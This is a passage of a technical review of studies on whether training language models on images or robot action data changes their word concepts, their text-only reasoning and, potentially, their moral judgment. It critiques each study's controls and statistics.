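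An R² of 0.70 describes how the gains differ between dimensions, not how much of the improvement images caused. Another of the study's measures suggests that something other than images improved GPT-4 a great deal. This measure is the gap, in standard deviations, between how well people agree with each other and how well a model agrees with them. On sight, the gap went from 1.44 for GPT-3.5 to −0.47 for GPT-4, meaning that GPT-4 agreed with individual raters better than they agreed with each other. But the biggest change was on taste, where the gap fell from 2.79 to 0.05, and smell improved about as much as sight, even though photographs don't capture taste or smell. In the Google pair, the gap on sight fell only from 2.10 to 1.79.

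### Larger text-only models show the same pattern

GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides training on images, including its other training data and its fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of images because the companies disclose so little about training. They mention that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4 on their test. As far as is publicly known, DeepSeek trained that model on text alone. If so, images are not necessary for GPT-4's level of agreement.

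In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions. The models rated their agreement with statements of the form "I relate this word to [X]" on a seven-point scale. The researchers grouped the dimensions into five components: sensory (colour, taste or smell, touch, visual form and sound), motor (self-motion), internal (emotion, good-or-bad polarity, morality and thought), social, and magnitude (space, quantity and time).

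The table gives the average correlation with people's ratings for three pairs of models from the study. In the first pair, both models are text-only and one is much larger. Each of the other pairs compares a text-only model with a vision-language model of the same size. (8B means 8 billion weights.)

| Component | Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | Qwen3 8B → Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen3 4B → Qwen3-VL 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
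| Sensory | −0.16 → 0.73 | 0.81 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.19 |
| Motor | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.38 → 0.56 | 0.54 → 0.54 |
| Internal | 0.74 → 0.75 | 0.72 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| Social | 0.71 → 0.83 | 0.83 → 0.76 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| Magnitude | 0.46 → 0.64 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.50 → 0.48 |

The Llama pair shows much the same pattern as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Agreement on the senses rose greatly while agreement on emotion, polarity and morality stayed the same, even though no images were involved. We would therefore expect a larger model to show the pattern that Xu and colleagues found even without training on images. The regression result is some evidence that images matter, since the gains in the OpenAI pair closely followed how strongly each dimension is tied to vision. But the dimensions tied to vision may also be the ones that small text-only models do worst on.

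The Qwen pairs are closer to matched pairs, and their sensory ratings moved away from people's after image training. Chlapanis and colleagues call this comparison suggestive rather than causal, because the models may also differ in their other data and fine-tuning. The drop from 0.81 to 0.30 is so large that the model probably still has information, such as how lemons taste, that its ratings don't reflect. The researchers also examined two small versions of Google's Gemma 3 with sparse autoencoders, a method that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. In the smallest version, explicit sensory ratings had a slightly negative correlation with people's. Yet in both versions they found internal features that tracked people's ratings, including sensory ones, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 on most dimensions. Picking the best match from many candidate features inflates these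 correlations, but small models probably encode more about how things look and taste than their ratings indicate.

### Concreteness in Llama with and without vision

Meta's Llama models seem to allow a cleaner test, because Meta built the vision version directly on the text-only one. In *Grounded Concreteness*, Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) compared Llama 3.1 with Llama 3.2 Vision at two sizes, using only text. They expected image training to help most with concrete words, as dual coding theory would predict, and reported that it did.

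The first test used 12,260 questions from seven standard collections, on subjects including school science, everyday reasoning and social situations. Each question's concreteness score was the average of its words' concreteness ratings. The smaller vision model answered 77.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.0% for its text-only counterpart. The larger vision model scored 85.5% and its text-only counterpart 78.8%. The vision models' lead was greatest on the most concrete questions.

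The second test measured how tightly words of similar concreteness cluster inside each model. Roy and colleagues flattened the models' representations into two-dimensional maps and calculated the average distance between words at the same level of concreteness. For the most concrete words, the average distance fell from 0.76 to 0.66 in the smaller pair of models and from 0.87 to 0.77 in the larger pair. They say the effect was largest for these words, but they report slightly larger drops for the most abstract words, from 0.87 to 0.75 and from 0.93 to 0.82. Flattening also distorts distances, so small differences on such maps are weak evidence either way.

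In the third test, the larger pair of models rated how concrete words are, and the researchers compared the spread of each model's ratings with the spread of people's. The mismatch was a little smaller for the vision model (9.4 against 10.1, where zero is a perfect match), and it shrank more clearly as words became more concrete. But the prompt asked for ratings from 1 to 7, while the human norms run from 1 to 5. Part of the mismatch may come from this difference in scales, and a model that tended to give lower ratings could seem closer to people than it is.

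### Frozen weights and the Llama result

A more basic problem with all three tests is that image training may not have changed how Llama handles text. Meta froze the language weights when it added vision, so image training at that stage could not have changed it. Meta then fine-tuned the vision models in several further rounds, and its announcement does not specify whether the language weights stayed frozen during those. *Llama Herd Expands* states that Llama 3.2 responds to text exactly as Llama 3.1 does, whereas IBM's *Meta Llama 3.2 models now available on watsonx* reports slight improvements in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.

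The uncertainty about later fine-tuning matters for the concreteness ratings, which came from fine-tuned models. It matters less for the questions, because Roy and colleagues say they used base models for those, the versions from before fine-tuning. The base models should have given the same answers with or without vision, but they differed by 9.5 points at the smaller size.

Another of the study's measurements suggests that either the language weights had changed after all or the two models in each pair received the text in different forms. Roy and colleagues measured how widely each word's attention spread over the rest of the text, and correlated that with the word's concreteness at every layer of the network. At the first layer, the correlation was −0.20 for both models in each pair. At the second layer, it was −0.32 for the smaller text-only model and −0.28 for its vision counterpart,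 and the larger pair also differed. These layers come before any that Meta added for images, so identical weights and input would have produced identical correlations.

The scores on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about physical objects, suggest that the set-up was at least partly responsible. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%. The smaller text-only Llama scored 35.3%, and its vision counterpart 71.9%. Lack of knowledge rarely puts a model that far below chance, so the text-only model probably often replied in a form that the scoring did not recognise. PIQA questions are also likely to be among the more concrete ones, so a formatting failure there would make the vision model's advantage appear to grow with concreteness. Without PIQA, the overall gap shrinks from 9.5 to 7.1 points in the smaller pair and from 6.7 to 5.4 in the larger.

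The larger vision model's biggest gain after PIQA was on a test about social interactions, where it scored 78.7% and the text-only model scored 65.1%. A gain like this would matter for moral judgment if it came from training on images, but images cannot explain it if the language weights were frozen. Qin and colleagues also found an unexplained difference between these two Llama models on text-only questions, so this pair is a poor basis for conclusions about image training until someone finds the cause. Comparing the released language weights directly would be a good start.

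Chlapanis and colleagues cite older work that supports a link with concreteness more directly. In 2021, Sandro Pezzelle and colleagues found that training on images brought earlier language models' representations closer to human judgments for pairs of concrete words, but helped little with abstract ones.

### How concreteness can raise agreement scores

Concreteness also complicates any study that compares how models and people arrange words. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) showed 40 German speakers three nouns at a time, such as the German words for "body", "face" and "figure", and asked them to pick the one least like the others. Together, the participants judged each of the 9,880 possible sets of three from 40 nouns once. Two words counted as similar if people seldom picked either one as the odd one out when both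 appeared in a set. The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare the distances between words in these judgments with those in five text-only models. The correlations ranged from 0.14 for GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec, an older system that gives each word a fixed list of numbers.

They then removed concreteness from the models by using a regression to predict each word's list of numbers from its concreteness rating and subtracting the prediction. When they repeated the comparison, agreement with people fell by 20.6% on average and by 26% for word2vec. Removing a word's length, frequency or similarity in spelling to other words reduced agreement by at most 7.6%. In every model, removing valence had a smaller effect than removing concreteness.

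Some of this comes from the choice of words. Iaia and colleagues drew their nouns from a set chosen to vary widely in concreteness, so concreteness probably had more influence than it would in a random sample. The study also used only forty words and no recent models. Still, the result shows how an agreement score could mislead. Suppose image training made a model separate "brick" and "spoon" more sharply from "justice", "mercy" and "cruelty", but didn't change the distances between those three value-laden concepts. Its agreement with people would still rise on a list of all five words.

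A researcher can avoid this by comparing abstract words only with other abstract words, or by removing the effect of concreteness before measuring agreement. Xu and colleagues similarly recalculated their correlations while controlling for concreteness. The pattern across dimensions hardly changed, so concreteness does not explain why models match people better on valence than on the senses.

### Rating a word and describing it

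A model that rates words as people do may still describe them quite differently. Besides the rating task, Chlapanis and colleagues gave the 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each. Answers for "art" might include a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert or creativity. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: sensorimotor experience, internal states and emotions, social content, and verbal associations. When the researchers used labels from human coders instead, the scores barely changed.

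For each category, the researchers measured whether the models used it for the same words as people did. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.38, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. In the rating task, the best model reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.87. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models achieved 78.4% of the human ceiling when rating and 31.8% when describing. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. A second experiment with different words and categories produced almost the same result for abstract words, and larger models did no better.

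So a model may rate "justice" as strongly related to emotion when asked, yet rarely mention feelings when it describes justice in its own words. The ability to mention feelings without being prompted may matter more for moral judgment. A person asking whether it is wrong to read a friend's diary does not usually list the relevant considerations, so the model has to bring up the friend's sense of betrayal by itself.

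Image training did not help with this in the two Qwen pairs. The average correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.27 at 8B and from 0.31 to 0.30 at 4B. The drop was larger for internal states and emotions, from 0.39 to 0.26 and from 0.41 to 0.25. Fine-tuning may be the cause, because models that had not yet been fine-tuned described words somewhat more like humans do. Across all 21 models, those trained on images did not clearly rank higher either. The text-only Llama 3.1 70B came first in this experiment, ahead of newer models trained on images, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. But in the second experiment it scored only 0.24 on abstract words, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was trained on images, led with 0.37.

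### What images and text reveal about objects

Training on images might change what words mean to a model less than expected, because much of what images contain is also available in text. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) tested this by comparing networks trained on images, text or both. They used 1,854 kinds of object and 278 attributes, such as being red, growing on trees or tasting good. For each attribute, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether an object has that attribute from a network's representation of the object. The representation of a rose, for example, came from photographs of roses in the image networks and from the word "rose" in the text networks.

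| Network | Training data | Score on object attributes |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP's image encoder | Images with captions | 50.1 |
| Gemma | Text | 49.8 |
| Swin-V2 | Images without captions | 47.0 |
| Untrained network | None | 15.4 |

The score is a probe's performance minus what it could achieve by guessing based on how common an attribute is. The text-only Gemma was almost level with the best image encoder. It did slightly better on a second test, which used people's ratings of 155 objects on 65 aspects of experience.

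More surprisingly, the image encoders also did well on attributes that no photograph shows directly, such as what an object is for. The probes may have found shortcuts, since a network that recognises food can predict fairly well which things taste good without representing anything about taste. For the same reason, similar scores do not prove that images and text teach the same things. But the networks largely succeeded and failed on the same attributes, so there is considerable overlap. These were separate networks rather than matched pairs, so the result concerns what images could add and does not show what happens when a developer adds them.

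The overlap may extend to danger, the attribute on the list closest to harm. Oneata and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple text-only word representations already captured whether something is dangerous. But judging whether somebody used a knife wrongly takes much more than knowing that knives are dangerous, and the study included no abstract concepts such as fairness.

### Whether any evaluative dimension moves

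In the OpenAI pair, the clearest gains were on perceptual dimensions and on concreteness and imageability, but image training is only one possible cause. The Qwen pairs, whose models are more closely matched, show no perceptual gain. The only sizeable gain on an evaluative dimension is Gemini's on valence, and PaLM's erratic ratings explain it at least as well as image training does. Where the text-only model rated reliably, agreement on valence, or on the component that includes polarity and morality, changed by 0.03 or less. This fits the expectation that people write enough about good and bad for a model to learn the difference from text.

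These scales capture only a small part of what value-laden words mean, though. "Earthquake" and "fraud" both have negative valence, but only fraud is a moral wrong. The morality scale measures how strongly a word relates to morality, so it does not show that "charity" is right and "murder" is wrong. Chlapanis and colleagues also report morality as part of an average with emotion, polarity and thought, which could hide a change in morality alone. A model could rate every word on these scales exactly as people do and still disagree with them about whether a particular act was cruel.

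## How training on images changes answers to text-only questions

A model's answers can improve even if its concepts stay the same. Someone may know that dolphins are mammals and still say no when asked whether a tank full of dolphins contains any mammals, because the fact doesn't come to mind. If training on images helped a model use what it already knows, the model would answer more questions correctly while its ratings of single words stayed about the same.

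### Turning photographs into text questions

Qin and colleagues built a test that requires knowledge of categories and gave it to their seven matched pairs of models. They started from GQA, a dataset of photographs that each come with questions and a list of the objects shown, their attributes and their relations to each other. They used templates to turn each list into a written description, so that the text-only model in each pair could take the same test as the vision-language model. One description mentions a dog on a yellow surfing board. A model can answer "Are there any dogs?" just by finding the word "dog" in the description.

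The researchers then replaced "dog" in the question with broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. One question about dogs led to four more, about canines, mammals, vertebrates and animals. The description never mentions mammals, so the model has to use the fact that dogs are mammals to answer "Are there any mammals?"

There were 29,604 questions about 1,342 scenes. Each question came with four decoys that asked about something absent from the scene, such as fruit, which brought the total to 148,020.

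### Scoring one question

A model gets credit for a question only if it also answers all four decoys correctly. Suppose a model gives these answers to the dog question and its broader versions (the results are invented):

| Question asks about | Main question | Decoys answered correctly | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | right | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| canines | right | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| mammals | right | 4 of 4 | 1 |
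| vertebrates | right | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| animals | right | 4 of 4 | 1 |

The model got 24 of 25 answers right but earned credit in only four of the five rows, so its overall accuracy is 80%. Conditional accuracy covers only the broader categories, and only when the model got the original question right. The model earned credit in three of those four rows, or 75%. Hierarchical consistency requires credit in every row, so the model scores zero for this dog.

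Random guessing would earn credit for a question only once in 32 times, and a model that always said yes would earn nothing. But a model that always said no would earn credit on about 40% of the test, because the right answer to both the question and its decoys is no, for example when the question asks about white dogs and the dog is brown. A model could therefore also raise its score just by becoming more inclined to say no.

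In six of the seven pairs, the vision-language model did better than its text-only twin, while LLaVA-1.5 did worse than Vicuna. But two of the six gains come from the Llama pairs, in which both models should have the same language weights by Meta's account, and a third comes from Molmo, which had instruction training that its twin lacked. The best evidence is Qwen2.5-VL's gain over Qwen2.5, which was the clearest, especially on the two stricter scores. Both models had instruction training, and Qin and colleagues list Qwen2.5-VL as not trained on GQA.

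Even this gain may not come from the images themselves. *A failure of Imagination* describes a stage of Qwen2.5-VL's training in which the whole model, including its language weights, learned to answer questions about pictures. This stage gave the model a lot of practice at working out what a scene contains and giving a short answer, which might also help with written scenes.

### Knowing a category and using it

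Qin and colleagues considered two explanations for the gains. Image training might change a model's knowledge of categories, or it might leave that knowledge mostly unchanged and help the model apply it.

There was little sign that training on images changed the models' knowledge. Most twins gave similar answers to direct questions about categories, and the arrangements of concepts in every pair correlated at 0.95 or more. The models' correlations with WordNet's hierarchy ranged from 0.38 to 0.43, and twins never differed by more than 0.01. The Qwen2.5 and Molmo pairs, which had the largest gains on the test, also had the lowest correlations between twins, at 0.95 and 0.96, so a small change in knowledge may have contributed to the gains.

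To study how models apply their knowledge, the researchers examined the Qwen2.5 pair's internal representations as the models processed the questions. A word's representation changes with its context, so they measured how much closer "dog" in the description was to "mammal" in the question than to the nearest decoy. Both models were more likely to answer correctly when this difference was larger, and the link was often stronger in the vision-language model. The vision-language model's representations of whole questions also separated true categories from decoys more clearly.

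These results favour the idea that image training helps a model apply what it knows. But Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, and the internal analyses cover only one pair. A model that had simply practised answering questions about scenes might show the same pattern.

### Removing an image direction from a model

One way to get causal evidence is to remove something visual from a model's internal processing and see which text tasks the model then does worse on. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models from six families.

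At each layer, a model represents every piece of its input as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Text and images produce different hidden states on average. Subtracting the average for images from the average for text gives a direction that runs from one to the other, which the researchers rescale to length 1:

v = (μ_text − μ_image) / ‖μ_text − μ_image‖

While the model works on a text question, they take each hidden state h and remove the part of it that lies along this direction:

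h_new = h − α(h · v)v

Here h · v measures how far h extends along v, and α sets how much of that to remove, so α = 1 removes all of it. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the direction was v = (0.6, 0.8). Then h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and with α = 1 the new state is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The new state has no component along v, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and it keeps the part of h at right angles to v.

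The main result comes from Chameleon-7B, an early-fusion model from Meta. In the navigation task, the model must determine whether a written series of steps and turns leads back to the start. Removing the direction at a single layer cut accuracy on this task from 42.0% to 14.4%, while accuracy on logic problems built from "true", "false", "and" and "or" rose by 5.6 points. Zhang and colleagues also removed randomly chosen directions, and none of these removals had as selective an effect.

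However, navigation questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing should score about 50%. Chameleon already scored below that, and losing only its ability to navigate would not lower its score to 14.4%. It must have stopped giving usable answers or become consistently wrong. The researchers acknowledge that on such tasks Chameleon's scores partly reflect changes in the kinds of answers it gives. In another run, removing the same direction at the same layer lowered the score by only 13.2 points, so the 27.6-point drop is not a reliable measure of the effect's size.

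Zhang and colleagues found better evidence in Qwen3-VL-8B. They gave it perspective-taking questions, which require working out how a scene looks from another position. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. When they removed the direction, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 27.3% on an easier set and from 68.7% to 26.0% on a harder one. The model still gave complete answers almost every time, so it had lost something it needs for spatial reasoning.

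The method leaves researchers many choices. In the larger Chameleon-30B, seven ways of finding a direction had no selective effect before the team found others that did. Not all spatial tasks suffer. Navigation hardly changed in Qwen3-VL-8B, and it improved by 39.3 points in one run of the 32B version.

### Whether the direction comes from image training

Zhang and colleagues removed Chameleon's direction from the text-only LLaMA-7B. LLaMA-7B's navigation accuracy fell by only 2.0 points, compared with 27.2 in Chameleon when they removed the direction from the same layers. They conclude that image training introduced Chameleon's dependence on the direction.

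This control is weaker than it looks because LLaMA-7B is a separately trained model of similar design, not an earlier version of Chameleon, which had images from the start of its training. The two networks' units don't correspond, so a direction found in one may have no meaning in the other. Zhang and colleagues say that moving a direction between unrelated models has no effect by default.

The Qwen models provide a more informative control because their vision-language versions were built from text-only ones. Removing Qwen2.5-VL's direction from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B lowered its score on the spatial task by 18.5 points more than its score on the logic task. So a model trained only on text already relied on something along that direction.

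For the Qwen3 pair, the difference was about 34 points in the text-only model and 30 in the vision-language model, though the text-only model also lost about 5 points on every task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that image training amplified and purified a structure that text had already produced. These figures support "purified" better than "amplified". The developer has not fully disclosed Qwen3's original training data, so the text-only model may not be a pure control.

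In the largest model, Qwen3-VL-32B, the direction affected more than spatial answers. Zhang and colleagues asked the model to recall colours and materials from written descriptions that mentioned no positions. Removing the direction cut its accuracy from 100% to 29% but barely changed its score on a logic puzzle about liars. The 8B model's accuracy on colours and materials fell only to 96%. Larger models may therefore use the direction for visual properties in general, though the evidence comes from a single model.

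### Counting shapes from written coordinates

If training on images teaches models to visualise what they read, it should improve their performance on text problems that a picture would make easy. *A failure of Imagination* tests this with short computer programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums. Each program lists the coordinates of every line, and the model has to count how many of each shape the drawing contains.

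The lines appear in random order, so the four sides of one rectangle may be far apart in the program. Both shapes have four sides, so the model must work out something about the angles as well as group the lines. The model gets a point only if it counts both shapes correctly. The task is much easier for a model that sees the finished drawing.

The study compared the 72B version of Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-VL, and Mistral NeMo with its vision version, Pixtral. The vision-language models did well when given the drawings, but about as badly as their text-only counterparts when given only the program. Even with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, they still did worse with the program than with the drawings.

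The researchers also trained probes to read the number of shapes from the models' internal representations of the programs. The probes worked better on the trained models than on an untrained network, but about equally well on both models in a pair. The researchers also tested how easily the representations of programs could be matched to an image encoder's representations of the drawings, and again the two models hardly differed. The result was the same with ordinary photographs and captions, so the unusual drawings do not explain it.

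The researchers call a model weakly multimodal if it can answer questions about pictures but processes text the same way a text-only model does. A strongly multimodal model would also form vision-like representations of what it reads. By these definitions, the models they tested are only weakly multimodal.

### Training a model to visualise text

Standard image training may fail to produce this ability because it teaches the model to answer questions about pictures without requiring a written description to put the model in the same internal state as the picture would. The researchers tried to add this requirement with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself.

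They made two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The teacher copy sees the drawing and its weights stay fixed. The student copy sees only the program. At the point where each would begin its answer, training pushes the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at every layer. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the average over examples of

(1/(L·d)) Σ ‖ĥ_student − ĥ_teacher‖²

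The sum runs over the L layers, d is the number of values in each hidden state, and ĥ is a hidden state rescaled to length 1. Neither copy receives an instruction to count shapes or any correct counts.

The student then usually did better on the text version of the task than both the original vision-language model and the text-only model. It kept this advantage in tests with up to eight shapes, although it had trained on drawings with at most four. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples. The student's scores on unrelated text tests fell slightly, from 60.3% to 59.1% on common sense and from 72.5% to 70.1% on exam questions.

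This is a proof of concept on one artificial task. Unlike the other models, the student had practised on thousands of drawing programs. Training another student on the same programs, but with each program paired with the wrong drawings, would help show how much of the gain comes from matching the right visual states.

### Relying on vision without becoming more accurate

Zhang and colleagues found that models depend on an image-related direction when they reason about space in text, whereas the shape-counting study found that image training brought no benefit. These findings are compatible because removing a direction shows that a model depends on it, but not that the model is more accurate than it would have been without image training. Strengthening the direction did not help Chameleon either, and it improved Qwen3-VL-8B's score on a spatial task by at most 3.3 points.

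The two studies' results also agree fairly well on Qwen2.5, the only model family that both examined closely in its text-only form. Zhang and colleagues found that the text-only version already depended on the direction, and the probes in the shape-counting study detected as much visual structure in the text-only version as in the vision-language one. The model had apparently learned some spatial structure from text before it trained on any images.

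The type of task probably matters too. Qwen2.5-VL improved on Qin and colleagues' written scenes, which closely resemble the picture questions it trained on, but not on drawing programs, which list coordinates and are less like those questions. How images enter training may also matter, since Wu and colleagues' largest model, which had pictures throughout its training, scored 4.4 points higher than its twin on text-only spatial problems. No study has varied the task and the training method together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

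### Losses of text ability

Image training can also make text answers worse, as in LLaVA's 14-point loss on exam questions. In their review of earlier work, Qin and colleagues note that Molmo did worse than Qwen2 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. They also cite a gain of about 8 points on a set of language tasks for FLAVA, an older model, but FLAVA received separate training for those tasks. Overall, they found more evidence that image training hurts performance on text than that it helps.

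Training on images can worsen a model's answers to text-only questions. One cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network had learned. Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, attributes some of the losses in small models to the language of captions, which is much poorer than ordinary text. Thousands of captions like "a brown dog on a beach" provide little practice with the arguments, conditions and other people's reasons that are common in discussions of right and wrong.

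Such losses don't always occur. Wu and colleagues' twins scored nearly the same on general language tests, with or without real pictures. But when losses do occur, they can distort a comparison of moral judgments. A vision-language model might misjudge a complicated story because it no longer follows the story well, even if its concept of fairness is as good as before.

### Small models and the BabyLM challenge

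If pictures supply information that text lacks, they should help most when a model has little text to learn from. Researchers could test this in the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, which is closer to the number a child hears than to the number used to train a commercial model.

The challenge's multimodal track also allowed images. According to *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025), the organisers supplied 50 million words of ordinary text, along with captioned images from two existing collections. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in this track beat the organisers' baseline models. Bylinina notes that some later models beat earlier baselines but fell behind on text-only grammar tests, and the organisers have since abandoned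 the track.

The text tests were poorly suited to finding a benefit from pictures, so these results are less discouraging than they seem. *Looking to Learn* (2025) lists the track's benchmarks. A major one, BLiMP, checks whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. More pictures of cats do not help a model learn that "the cats sleeps" is ungrammatical.

Bylinina designed an experiment to look for benefits where they seem more likely. A language model normally starts training with a random list of numbers for each word. For words that label parts of pictures, Bylinina instead calculated the starting list from those parts. The list for "banana", for example, was an average of the numbers an image encoder produced for bananas in pictures. The encoders had trained on images without any text. The language model then trained on about 10 million words of text, with no further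 visual information. A comparison model trained on the same text in the same order but started with random numbers for every word.

Bylinina tried nine versions, combining three image encoders with three vocabulary sizes. All nine improved on a test of what objects are like, by 1.3 points on average, while grammar scores showed no consistent change. The gain disappeared when the test sentences included distracting information, which suggests that the added knowledge was not very robust.

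In a second test, models chose between sentences such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green". Over three runs, the model with the visual start scored 2.2 to 2.9 points higher than its twin, and the advantage was largest for colour. Words with pictures are also more common in the training text, so Bylinina could not show that the benefit was specific to those words.

The experiment used tiny models and added visual information only at the start, which is very different from how developers build vision-language models. But it isolates the effect of visual information unusually well, and it showed a small gain in knowledge of how things look.

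### From objects to people

Bylinina also reports results from EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world that includes questions about people. The table shows the average change from a visual start for some of its categories:

| Subject of the questions | Change in points | Versions that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Number | +6.5 | 6 of 9 |
| Quantitative properties | +3.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Materials | +2.2 | 6 of 9 |
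| Social relations | +0.3 | 5 of 9 |
| Social interactions | −0.8 | 3 of 9 |
| Spatial relations | −1.0 | 1 of 9 |
| Social properties | −1.4 | 2 of 9 |

The gains did not extend to social knowledge or spatial relations. Spatial relations may not have improved because an average picture of a cup doesn't show what the cup is next to. The samples were small, and a model trained on only 10 million words may have learned too little about people for any benefit to show.

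These social questions are the closest the studies come to testing moral judgment. The other gains are on tasks about how things look, where they are or what category they belong to. Qin and colleagues even removed categories they considered too abstract, along with many of the concepts in them.

Zhang and colleagues included a task on how a typical person would judge the cause of an event, sometimes in a story with a moral element. When they removed the image direction from Chameleon, its accuracy on this task rose from 20% to 28%. But the questions have yes-or-no answers, so both scores are well below the 50% expected from guessing and aren't useful evidence about whether the direction matters for moral reasoning.

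Qin and colleagues' explanation suggests one way that image training could improve moral judgments. Recognising that a dog in a story is a mammal resembles recognising that reading a friend's diary is a betrayal of trust, because in both cases the model has to apply a category that the text does not mention. If image training improved this skill in general, the model's moral judgments might improve even if its concept of betrayal did not change.

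Another of their analyses makes this less likely. They used photographs to measure how closely an object resembles other members of a category. Horses look like other equines, for example, while a dog looks little like many other vertebrates. On the category questions where Qwen2.5-VL had beaten its text-only twin, Qwen2.5, it was more accurate when the resemblance was stronger (slope 0.52, standard error 0.19). The slope for Qwen2.5 was 0.23 (standard error 0.17). The difference between the slopes is not much larger than the uncertainty in either, so this is only a hint that the benefit depends on visual resemblance.

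If training on images helps mainly with concepts whose examples look alike, moral categories should gain little. Reading someone's diary and repeating a secret over dinner can both be betrayals, but photographs of the two would have almost nothing in common.

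## What training on physical action adds

A photograph of a glass at the edge of a table does not show what would happen if someone pushed it. A robot's recording of the push would include the camera images from before and after it, and the command that moved the arm. *SIMPACT* (2025) argues that vision-language models understand physical dynamics poorly because their training pictures are static and never connect a change to the action that caused it. Learning this connection could matter for moral judgment, since harming someone usually means doing something that has a bad result.

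### How a model learns to move a robot

*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train a vision-language-action model on recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person steering the robot. The model learns to produce the movements that came next at each moment in the recording.

A language model outputs symbols, so the simplest way to train it on movement is to divide each joint's range into numbered steps and assign a symbol to each step. A sequence of 50 positions for a seven-joint arm would take 350 symbols, which developers can compress. The model then trains as it did on text, by predicting the next symbol. This method is slow, and one such model takes about 0.75 seconds to produce one second of movement.

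Many newer models add an action expert, a smaller network that outputs the movement directly as numbers. In training, developers mix the recorded movement a with random noise ω to get τa + (1 − τ)ω, where τ is between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict ω − a. If the recorded movement is 4 cm, the noise is −2 cm and τ is 0.5, the network receives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1 and should output −2 − 4 = −6, which points from the movement towards the noise. To control the robot, the network starts from pure noise and takes several small steps in the opposite direction to reach a usable movement.

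Both methods train the model to copy the recorded movement, not to predict its result. The recordings show the result in the next camera images, but a model could learn to copy a careful pour without learning what happens when liquid spills. Standard robot training may therefore teach a model less about consequences than the same recordings could.

### Simulated housework turned into sentences

Language models can also be given physical experience without a robot, an approach Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried in *Language Models Meet World Models*. They used a simulated household called VirtualHome, where a search program looked for sequences of actions that completed chores. It earned 2 points for each part of the goal it achieved and lost 0.1 for each step. Other simulated characters wandered and moved things at random. The researchers turned records of all this activity into written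 exercises, such as planning a chore, counting the objects in a place and following an object from room to room. They trained four language models on the exercises, then tested the models on text questions.

The table shows scores before and after training for two of the models, out of 100:

| Task | GPT-J (6B) | LLaMA (13B) |
|---|---|---|
| List the rooms an object passed through | 33.9 → 98.7 | 38.8 → 97.0 |
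| Count the objects in a place | 30.4 → 67.0 | 29.4 → 79.4 |
| Say where an object was before or after a given room | 30.0 → 34.5 | 28.5 → 79.0 |
| Pick an object relevant to a chore | 77.8 → 85.4 | 82.0 → 86.6 |
| Pick an object irrelevant to a chore | 35.2 → 39.5 | 43.2 → 30.3 |
| Infer an activity from its end state | 69.1 → 74.4 | 74.1 → 68.3 |

The largest gains are mostly on tasks that closely resemble the exercises. Xiang and colleagues asked about irrelevant objects because a model that had only memorised which words occur together could pick a relevant object but would struggle to pick an irrelevant one. LLaMA's score on this question fell by 13 points.

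The researchers also trained a smaller model, GPT-Neo, leaving out one exercise at a time. Without the object-following exercise, its score on that task was 29.9, about the same as before any training (30.8). But its counting score rose from 22.7 to 35.1 without the counting exercise, a larger gain than with it, so some skill carried over from the other exercises.

To limit forgetting, Xiang and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, and penalised changes that would affect weights important for the model's earlier abilities. The quantity that training minimises is

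L = L_new + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_new is the error on the exercises, θᵢ* is a weight's original value, θᵢ is its new value, Fᵢ estimates how much the earlier abilities depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. GPT-J's ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed. When the researchers fine-tuned it without these protections, its score for picking relevant objects fell from 77.8 to 51.3.

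However, the language models only read sentences about what simulated characters had done, and never saw or moved anything themselves. The experiment therefore shows that extra text about objects and places helps models answer questions about them. Training another model on similar sentences written by a simple program, with no simulated household, would show whether the simulation added anything. The models also could learn little about ethics from the household, because only one of its 36 actions, "greet", is clearly social.

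### Later work with simulators

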